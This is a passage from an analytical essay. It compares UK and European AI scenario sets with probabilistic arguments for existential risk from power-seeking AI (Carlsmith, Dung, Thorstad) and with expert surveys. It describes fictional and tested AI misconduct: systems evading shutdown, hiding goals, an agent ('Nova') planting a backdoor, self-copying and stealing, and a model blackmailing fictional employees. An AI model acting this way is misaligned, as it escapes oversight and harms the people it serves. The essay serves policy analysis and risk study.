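| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI share prices fall. AI writes nearly all code but struggles with open-ended work, and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best. Businesses and criminals both benefit, and a few rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown.

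In the scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Laws, customs and a shortage of compute keep people involved in Augmented Growth, and wages rise, while firms in Transformation Economy replace their staff. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and the leading system hides its goals while it runs critical infrastructure.

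In Transformation Economy, the scores determine the events. Access is 1, so two American companies supply the systems that most people rely on. Adoption is 5 and displacement is 4, so most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. As a result, people without wages spend less, profits flow abroad, and the government collects less income tax while paying more in benefits. Britain therefore gets almost no extra growth from a hugely productive technology.

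The scores don't determine this result. Take-Off has even higher displacement, yet its economy grows fast because the rich spend more and companies invest. The writers judged whether lost wages would drag down the economy, and a treasury official would want to know their reasons. The scores are also approximate. Slow Burn gets a 3 for access in its narrative and a 2 in an annex.

### What changed after 2023

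The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the original set, which officials wrote quickly to inform Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The Office has since replaced its slowest future, "AI Disappoints", with "Slow Burn", because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively. One reason for the change is that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, grew from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

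The Office also separated job losses from adoption, since a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone. It merged two scenarios about very advanced AI into Take-Off and added a new one, Augmented Growth. The 2023 set had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts consulted thought a good outcome would require government action, which the scenarios did not include.

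Both sets leave out new British policy so that departments can test their own, although the Office admits it is implausible that Britain would do nothing until 2030. Foreign governments act in these stories, and in Take-Off the American government controls access to the best systems, so Britain looks oddly passive. None of the narratives is therefore an attempt to predict the most likely future.

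The Office gives no probabilities because it thinks more data and calculation can't resolve uncertainty this deep. That is a fair reason not to print a precise figure, but a department with a limited budget still has to judge how likely each future is. A precaution that costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion, but only in Take-Off, is worth buying if Take-Off is more than 10% likely. Officials who give all five futures equal weight are in effect assuming that each is 20% likely.

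### What members of the public made of them

For the 2023 set, the research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended two workshops, the first in person and the second online. They discussed how much AI's safety, capability, use and constraints mattered to them, read about the five scenarios, and then reconsidered their priorities. The second workshop covered what could be done about the risks and who should do it.

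Participants put safety first and were willing to give up some capability for it. They preferred the AI Disappoints scenario, where, as one said, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Its main drawback was wasted money.

Participants liked some aspects of the other four futures, such as faster medical research, safer driverless cars, and watches that detect a heart attack and call for help. Some also expected AI to make their work easier. But participants feared terrorism, sophisticated fraud, and a loss of human autonomy and social contact. They thought job losses were inevitable and wondered how an economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. Many wanted the government to make companies pay for retraining.

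This is weak evidence about public opinion, as the Government Office for Science acknowledges. The sample was small, and the scenarios emphasised risks, so people who chose the dullest future were partly choosing the one with the fewest disasters. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they read the scenarios, so the scenarios don't explain all of their caution. Participants never saw Augmented Growth, which would have been a better test of whether they wanted less AI or only fewer dangers.

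### A European set with two endings for each story

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents scenarios ranging from stalled progress to an intelligence explosion. They begin in mid-2025, and some continue until 2032.

| Scenario | Main story | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs short, and companies turn to smaller, cheaper models | AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool | Criminals use downloadable models for a wave of cyberattacks |
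| Big AI | A few American companies dominate the market for AI agents | A European company becomes a serious rival | Europe can't do without the American companies |
| Diplomacy | An AI escapes and steals money, and governments start to cooperate | A treaty licenses advanced AI | A US–China pause starts to give way |
| Arms race | The United States and China build secret military AI | War over Taiwan | An uneasy standoff between three blocs |
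| Take-off | AI automates AI research and improves itself | Plenty for all, with machines helping to govern | AI pursues hidden goals |

The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

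Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government then commented on drafts. The team excluded people with direct ties to industry. The arms race originally led to open conflict, and the team added the standoff after reviewers argued that the rivals might act more cautiously.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the reviewers, as was Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups. Three other reviewers had advised on one of the British sets. When these accounts agree, for instance that a race could leave companies with AI whose goals they can't check, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent accounts would be.

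The British narratives mostly describe the world in 2030, while the European ones describe events step by step. In Diplomacy, a company releases an agent called Nova in September 2027. When a user tells it to make quick profits from cryptocurrency, Nova finds a back door it had planted months earlier while helping with the company's security, and copies itself to rented servers. It makes about $140,000, mostly through scams and theft, before the company and the American military shut the copies down. An official who reads this can ask who would have noticed the back door and who had the authority to switch off the servers. Paired endings also help, because readers can look for the point where the two stories diverge.

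### One policy in two futures

The second endings of both Plateau ("Decentralised mayhem") and Big AI ("Silicon blackmail") include a ban on releasing open-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

In "Decentralised mayhem", an American company releases a powerful open model in late 2027, with safeguards that are supposed to resist tampering. A research group removes them in December. Hackers then use uncensored versions against shops, delivery networks and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China pass a ban in 2028, but the model has already spread across the internet and nobody can recall it.

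In Silicon blackmail, the American president bars cloud companies in early 2027 from hosting the training of such models. Europeans lose their main alternative to five American companies, which quietly divide up the market. When Brussels tries to regulate them, they begin to suspend their services across the EU.

The Government Office for Science suggests four questions for a test like this, and the answers differ sharply.

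| Question | Decentralised mayhem | Silicon blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the ban easier or harder? | Harder, because European public services rely on open models | Easier, because the leading AI companies want it |
| Does it succeed? | Only if it comes before the 2027 release | It limits open models but leaves Europe dependent |
| Who gains and who loses? | Hacking victims gain, while users of free models lose | American AI companies gain, while European firms lose |
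| What should the government do now? | Act early and improve cyberdefences | Secure an alternative supplier first |

The first ending of Big AI helps explain the difference. America restricts open models in that ending too, but Europe has a competitive AI company and a large data centre of its own, so it can resist pressure when one American firm leaves. This suggests pairing an early ban with support for other suppliers. A government that had read only Decentralised mayhem might have missed the need for that support.

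The test can't show whether a ban is a good idea, because the writers decided that the safeguards would fail. The Centre for Future Generations also left out combinations in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Leaving them out makes sense when preparing for emergencies, but it biases the test in favour of a ban.

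### Where a set can still mislead

Both teams removed combinations that made no sense, then chose among the rest partly for variety or usefulness, so a future's inclusion in the set is weak evidence of how likely it is.

Scenarios written for governments may also soften the extreme outcomes. Take-Off stops in 2030 with a misaligned system in control of critical infrastructure, and mentions a possible existential threat only in a short outlook to 2040. Its account of rivalry over chips refers to "strategically sensitive areas" without naming Taiwan. In the European set, China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in another. There may be innocent reasons for the difference, since Take-Off's set ends in 2030 and has an annex that discusses Taiwan's chip industry. But an official planning for a chip shortage would learn more from the European set's blunter account.

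According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wants the British set to become a "shared baseline" across departments. This would make departments' plans easier to compare, but the plans would also share any blind spots, and planners can anchor on a set of scenarios just as they can on a single story. The health department has already narrowed the set, assuming that AI would be highly capable and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Those three are useful for studying the strain that advanced AI would put on hospitals. But the department left out Slow Burn, which would cause the most problems for a plan relying on AI because public opposition discourages the use of AI in health care.

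The scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody has to admit that a forecast failed, but events can still contradict parts of them. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, when METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. A slowdown could still come later, but this version is already out of date. The British annex lists what changed between the two sets but doesn't grade the old one, whereas the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. Grading the old set would show departments which parts of the new one to trust least.

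## Detailed stories compared with abstract arguments for existential risk

The British and European scenarios describe events but give no probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead divides the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives a probability for each, without a story about companies, spies or dates of disaster.

### Carlsmith's six premises

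Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He gives each probability on the assumption that all the earlier claims are true. The last column shows what happens at the same step in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

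| Claim | Probability | Running total | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | OpenBrain is racing DeepCent |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | Training rewards success but can test honesty only where somebody can check |
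| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | Agent-4 makes its successor loyal to itself |
| This grows until nearly all humans have lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% | Both countries hand factories to their AIs |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone |

The argument depends on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner has a reason to seek power whatever its goals are. Carlsmith contrasts such a planner with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

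His doubts are mostly about how people would react. He expects ordinary testing to expose many badly behaved systems and smaller accidents to give warning before a very large one. A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less severe than humans losing control.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but left the six figures in the report unchanged. He never put much weight on those figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his own central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and thought this was far too confident.

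### Dung's five premises

Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues for a bolder conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises are:

- Humanity can build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
- If humanity can build such AI, it will.
- If it does, some of this AI will be misaligned.
- If some is misaligned, some will try to disempower humanity.
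- If it tries, it will succeed by 2100.

The final premise of Dung's argument is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed when it tried. A reader who thinks people would defeat the AI therefore has to reject Dung's first premise. Carlsmith treats success as a separate question and assigns it a probability of 40%.

Dung supports that premise by pointing out that humans dominate other mammals because of their mental abilities, and that AI can also copy itself and work without rest. Carlsmith is warier of such comparisons, noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

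Dung also puts more weight on the number of builders. If many companies and states can eventually make such AI, all of them have to align it on the first try. If 20 organisations each had an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that all 20 succeed would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That figure would be higher if they shared a reliable method. An early aligned AI might also stop the others' mistakes from spreading, though Dung thinks this depends on several optimistic assumptions.

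He gives no probabilities and invites readers to supply their own. Someone who accepts the final premise and gives each of the others 80% would get 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### From wanting power to taking over

Both arguments depend on AI systems wanting power badly enough to take it from everyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that their defenders haven't shown this. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but says it doesn't follow that an agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. For example, money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

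An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous. For example, nobody would need to fear one that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea. Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will disastrously misread their instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible reasons. That refusal is weak evidence, because an AI can be good at moral reasoning without having moral goals, as Dung argues, and Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in the tests that Amodei describes.

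Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical version is better. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on gives a choice of ten. If someone assigns values to the 11 outcomes at random, there is a 10 in 11 chance that the best one requires staying on.

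But developers don't assign values at random. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her. Someone could write down the opposite preference, but that doesn't make it likely that he would have had it. He also imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the AI's options, a huge set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that it can never leave. If we judge by counting possible goals, most AIs would go there. Either Dreamland is an easy way to make AI safe or counting possible goals is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

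He concludes that the argument needs more definite assumptions about how developers build and train these systems. A story has to supply them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets its goals from a particular kind of training, so researchers can ask whether such training has that effect. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the argument somewhat more definite without a story, by restating Carlsmith's premises as claims that researchers can compare with evidence. One of these claims is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use.

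A story also has to describe what people do in the meantime. Carlsmith's $1 trillion disaster happens only if nobody responds adequately to earlier warnings, but he doesn't say what the warnings are or who ignores them. *AI 2027* gives details like these, including a leaked memo and a committee that votes 6–4. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that writers on the subject have concentrated on showing that AI could seize vast power, but also need to show that humans would lose theirs as a result.

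### Why added detail can mislead

Each thing that a story supplies is also something that might not happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, discuss what they call the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every future in which China steals an AI system and humanity then loses control is also a future in which humanity loses control. The more detailed description therefore can't be more probable than the shorter one, even if it sounds more convincing.

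People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, some forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates. Yudkowsky discussed the experiment in *Conjunction Fallacy*, long before the Sable story. He notes that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman found such errors among experts as well as lay people, and even when the same people judged both statements.

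The forecasters' higher estimate was partly reasonable, because the invasion gave them a plausible cause that the others may not have thought of. But anyone who learns of such a cause should raise their estimate for a suspension of any kind by at least as much. In the same way, a reader can reasonably conclude from a story that an AI takeover is more likely than they had thought, but not that the takeover in the story is more likely than a takeover in general.

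In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky asks a futurist who has predicted an arms race, "how do you know it will be China?" *AI 2027* has a reason for choosing China, which has more AI compute than any other rival to the United States.

A year earlier, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) described a related habit in *The simulation heuristic*. They argue that people often judge how likely an event is by imagining it unfold, which they distinguish from recalling examples. Someone judging the risk of a plane crash can recall real crashes, but someone judging the risk of an AI takeover has to imagine one because none has happened. According to the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, a conclusion can then seem convincing because it fits easily into a good scenario.

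The habit can also lead people to underestimate a danger. A reader who can't picture how software would defeat an army may dismiss the possibility, even though the reader may just be failing to imagine it. The habit may also make good futures seem less likely than they are, since writers find them harder to describe step by step.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

A story with ten steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of

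0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

But if 20 independent routes lead to the same disaster, and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

So a critic can be right that every individual story is very unlikely, and still be wrong to dismiss the danger.

Both results depend on how the parts are related. Suppose somebody judges ten steps separately, gives each 80%, and forgets that they share a cause. Perhaps alignment is either very hard, in which case each step is 98% likely, or fairly easy, in which case each is 62% likely. If the two cases are equally probable, each step still averages 80%, but the chance of all ten is

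½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 41%,

almost four times the simple answer.

Shared causes usually have the opposite effect on a list of routes to disaster, making it less likely that at least one of them happens. Suppose all 20 routes require a misaligned AI, which has a 10% chance of existing, and each then independently has a 10% chance of leading to disaster. Each route still has a 1% chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 9%, compared with 18% if the routes were independent. Twenty ways for an AI to kill people are mostly not 20 separate reasons to worry, because nearly all of them depend on the AI wanting to kill people.

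Sceptics can also underestimate the risk by splitting the argument into many stages and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith takes it seriously. People are reluctant to give any claim a very high probability, so adding stages lowers the final estimate. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can give the conclusion at most 53% with six premises, and at most 12% with 20. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they underestimate the probability of the later ones. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for takeovers that don't fit his six steps.

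He checked his estimate by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also give about 5%. He admits the check is weak, because he had grown used to the longer version and was trying to keep the answers consistent. But he is right that merging premises doesn't remove the problem. A single premise can contain several unstated steps, and some events require many things to happen.

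The estimate depends heavily on which outcome the writer breaks into steps. If survival requires ten separate successes at 80% each, multiplying them gives an 11% chance of survival. A writer who multiplies the stages of one outcome should therefore try the same with the opposite outcome. Carlsmith did this by estimating the chance that each of his premises would turn out false.

### Predicting the ending without the path

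Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this arithmetic by predicting only how the Sable story ends. Chess is the usual example of an ending that is easier to predict than the path to it. A novice playing a strong engine can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the engine, but the novice can be almost certain of losing.

This is right about chess, where ratings turn past results into forecasts. If one player's rating is *D* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

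1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 800 points gives about 0.01, and the gap between a novice and a leading engine is much larger.

Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and engines have beaten people in a huge number of games. Nobody has a comparable record or rating for taking over the world. Chess players also start with equal forces. An engine left with only its king can't beat anybody, however well it calculates. Humans start with the power stations, factories and armies, and an escaped AI has none of these. The chess analogy therefore assumes much of what a takeover story has to explain, which is how the AI gets enough resources for its skill to matter.

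The analogy is more convincing once people have handed the army and most of the economy over to AI systems that are far better at strategy than they are. By then, it hardly matters that nobody can predict what those systems will do next. Before then, it matters how AI systems would gain control, because people might be able to stop them.

Failing to find a credible path is evidence against the conclusion, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Take someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a workable route exists. If a good team would find an existing route 60% of the time, and it finds none, the estimate should fall to

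(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI would have a way to kill everyone, and a team looks for one and fails. If the team would find an existing way only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%. People are probably much better at finding the routes open to an AI of roughly human ability than those open to a superintelligence. RAND's search for ways to kill everyone also left two possibilities open.

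The argument that a superintelligence would think of something people can't is a fair reason to give less weight to people's failure to find a route to existential catastrophe. It isn't evidence that such a route exists, and using it to answer every objection makes the claim that one exists impossible to test.

### What surveys of experts show

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, comes closest to comparing stories with arguments directly. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, including these:

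| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 77% |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% |

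The answers formed two clusters, one from people who see AI as a controllable tool and one from people who see it as an uncontrollable agent. This largely matches how Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the writers of takeover stories.

Each respondent then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. One was a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and another was the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the case for concern. The others were an older essay on the dangers of technology in general and, for comparison, a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became very slightly more worried on average, but Field found no significant difference between the texts. They found Russell's summary the most plausible. When asked what was wrong with the reading, one respondent complained of "the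 usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate difference. A short extract also can't show how a book-length story affects readers. But the result doesn't support the idea that a vivid story easily changes experts' minds.

Field found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

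In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts for probabilities on 24 risks. The experts took part in three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasons and revising their answers. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%.

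These figures are much less alarming than a comparison with Carlsmith's suggests. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, or did comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the financial threshold, costing about $160 billion in 2021 dollars. The risks also overlap. A single AI-designed virus could count both as a weapon and as a dangerous capability, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Treating the risks as independent would therefore overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, which would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, for 18 independent dangers with a 10% chance each.

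The older figure cited for extinction comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Carlsmith's 5% covers a shorter period but a broader outcome, because it includes cases where people permanently lose power but survive.

### The same total from different futures

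Two people can also give the same figure for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts. They start with the chance *p*₁ that AI able to do all human work arrives, and the chance *p*₂ that it then takes over the main decisions. It may be misaligned from the beginning (*p*₃), or start out aligned but fail to correct its goals when circumstances change (*p*₄). Together these give

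p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

Nine sets of values for the formula were chosen to match totals that well-known people have given. The values are illustrations and not those people's views. Three sets give totals between 15% and 20%, and the formula's other branches show how different the futures behind those totals are.

| | All four at 50% | "Machines of Loving Grace" | "Grok Will Know Better" |
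|---|---|---|---|
| *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Such AI never arrives | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| It arrives but doesn't take over | 25% | 70% | 20% |
| It takes over, and disaster follows | 18.8% | 19.5% | 15.2% |
| It takes over, and people flourish | 6.2% | 10.5% | 64.8% |

Someone who holds the middle view expects people to stay in charge, while someone who holds the right-hand view expects to live well with machines in charge, so they would disagree about policy despite their similar totals. Halving the chance of a takeover halves the risk in every column, but it also lowers the chance of a very good future by about 32 percentage points in the right-hand column and three in the left-hand one.

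The formula counts existential risk from AI only if AI takes over, so a dictator who uses obedient AI to rule forever would fall under "doesn't take over". Growiec and Prettner leave out deliberate misuse and accidents, and say the total risk is therefore higher.

### What each form does better

An abstract argument covers many stories at once. Carlsmith's premises fit *AI 2027* and, with small changes, the Sable story and Clymer's U3 story, so showing that one plot is absurd does little to weaken them. But his argument leaves out bad futures that don't require misaligned AI, such as coups or the milder outcome in which people live comfortably but lose their influence. Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction could cause a loss of control even if somebody solved alignment.

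Abstract arguments and detailed stories expose different gaps. Thorstad found a weak inference by separating claims that others had treated as one. This would have been hard to do in a story, where an AI that wants power simply takes it. Writing a story is a better way to find missing steps, such as the verification technology that Plan A turned out to need.

Stories are easier to test, at least in their early chapters. Forecasters could grade *AI 2027* within a year, whereas Carlsmith's 5% would be compatible with either outcome in 2070. His separate premises are more useful than the total, because readers can update them one at a time. Someone who now regards the first two as certain, because companies can build such systems and plainly want to, would get

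0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%,

about twice his original figure, without becoming any more pessimistic about alignment.

A story doesn't have to be probable to be useful for planning. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of arguing over exact probabilities, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. An official can rehearse a response to an event in a story, such as a stolen model or a leaked memo, but not to an abstract premise such as "some of this power-seeking will scale".

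Stories may also persuade more people because more people will read them, but that makes their errors more harmful. Carlsmith warns that his whole picture feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and that visions of this kind are usually wrong. He also says that most people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. *AI 2027* is far more specific than anything in his report, and its readers have to keep the same warning in mind while following the plot.
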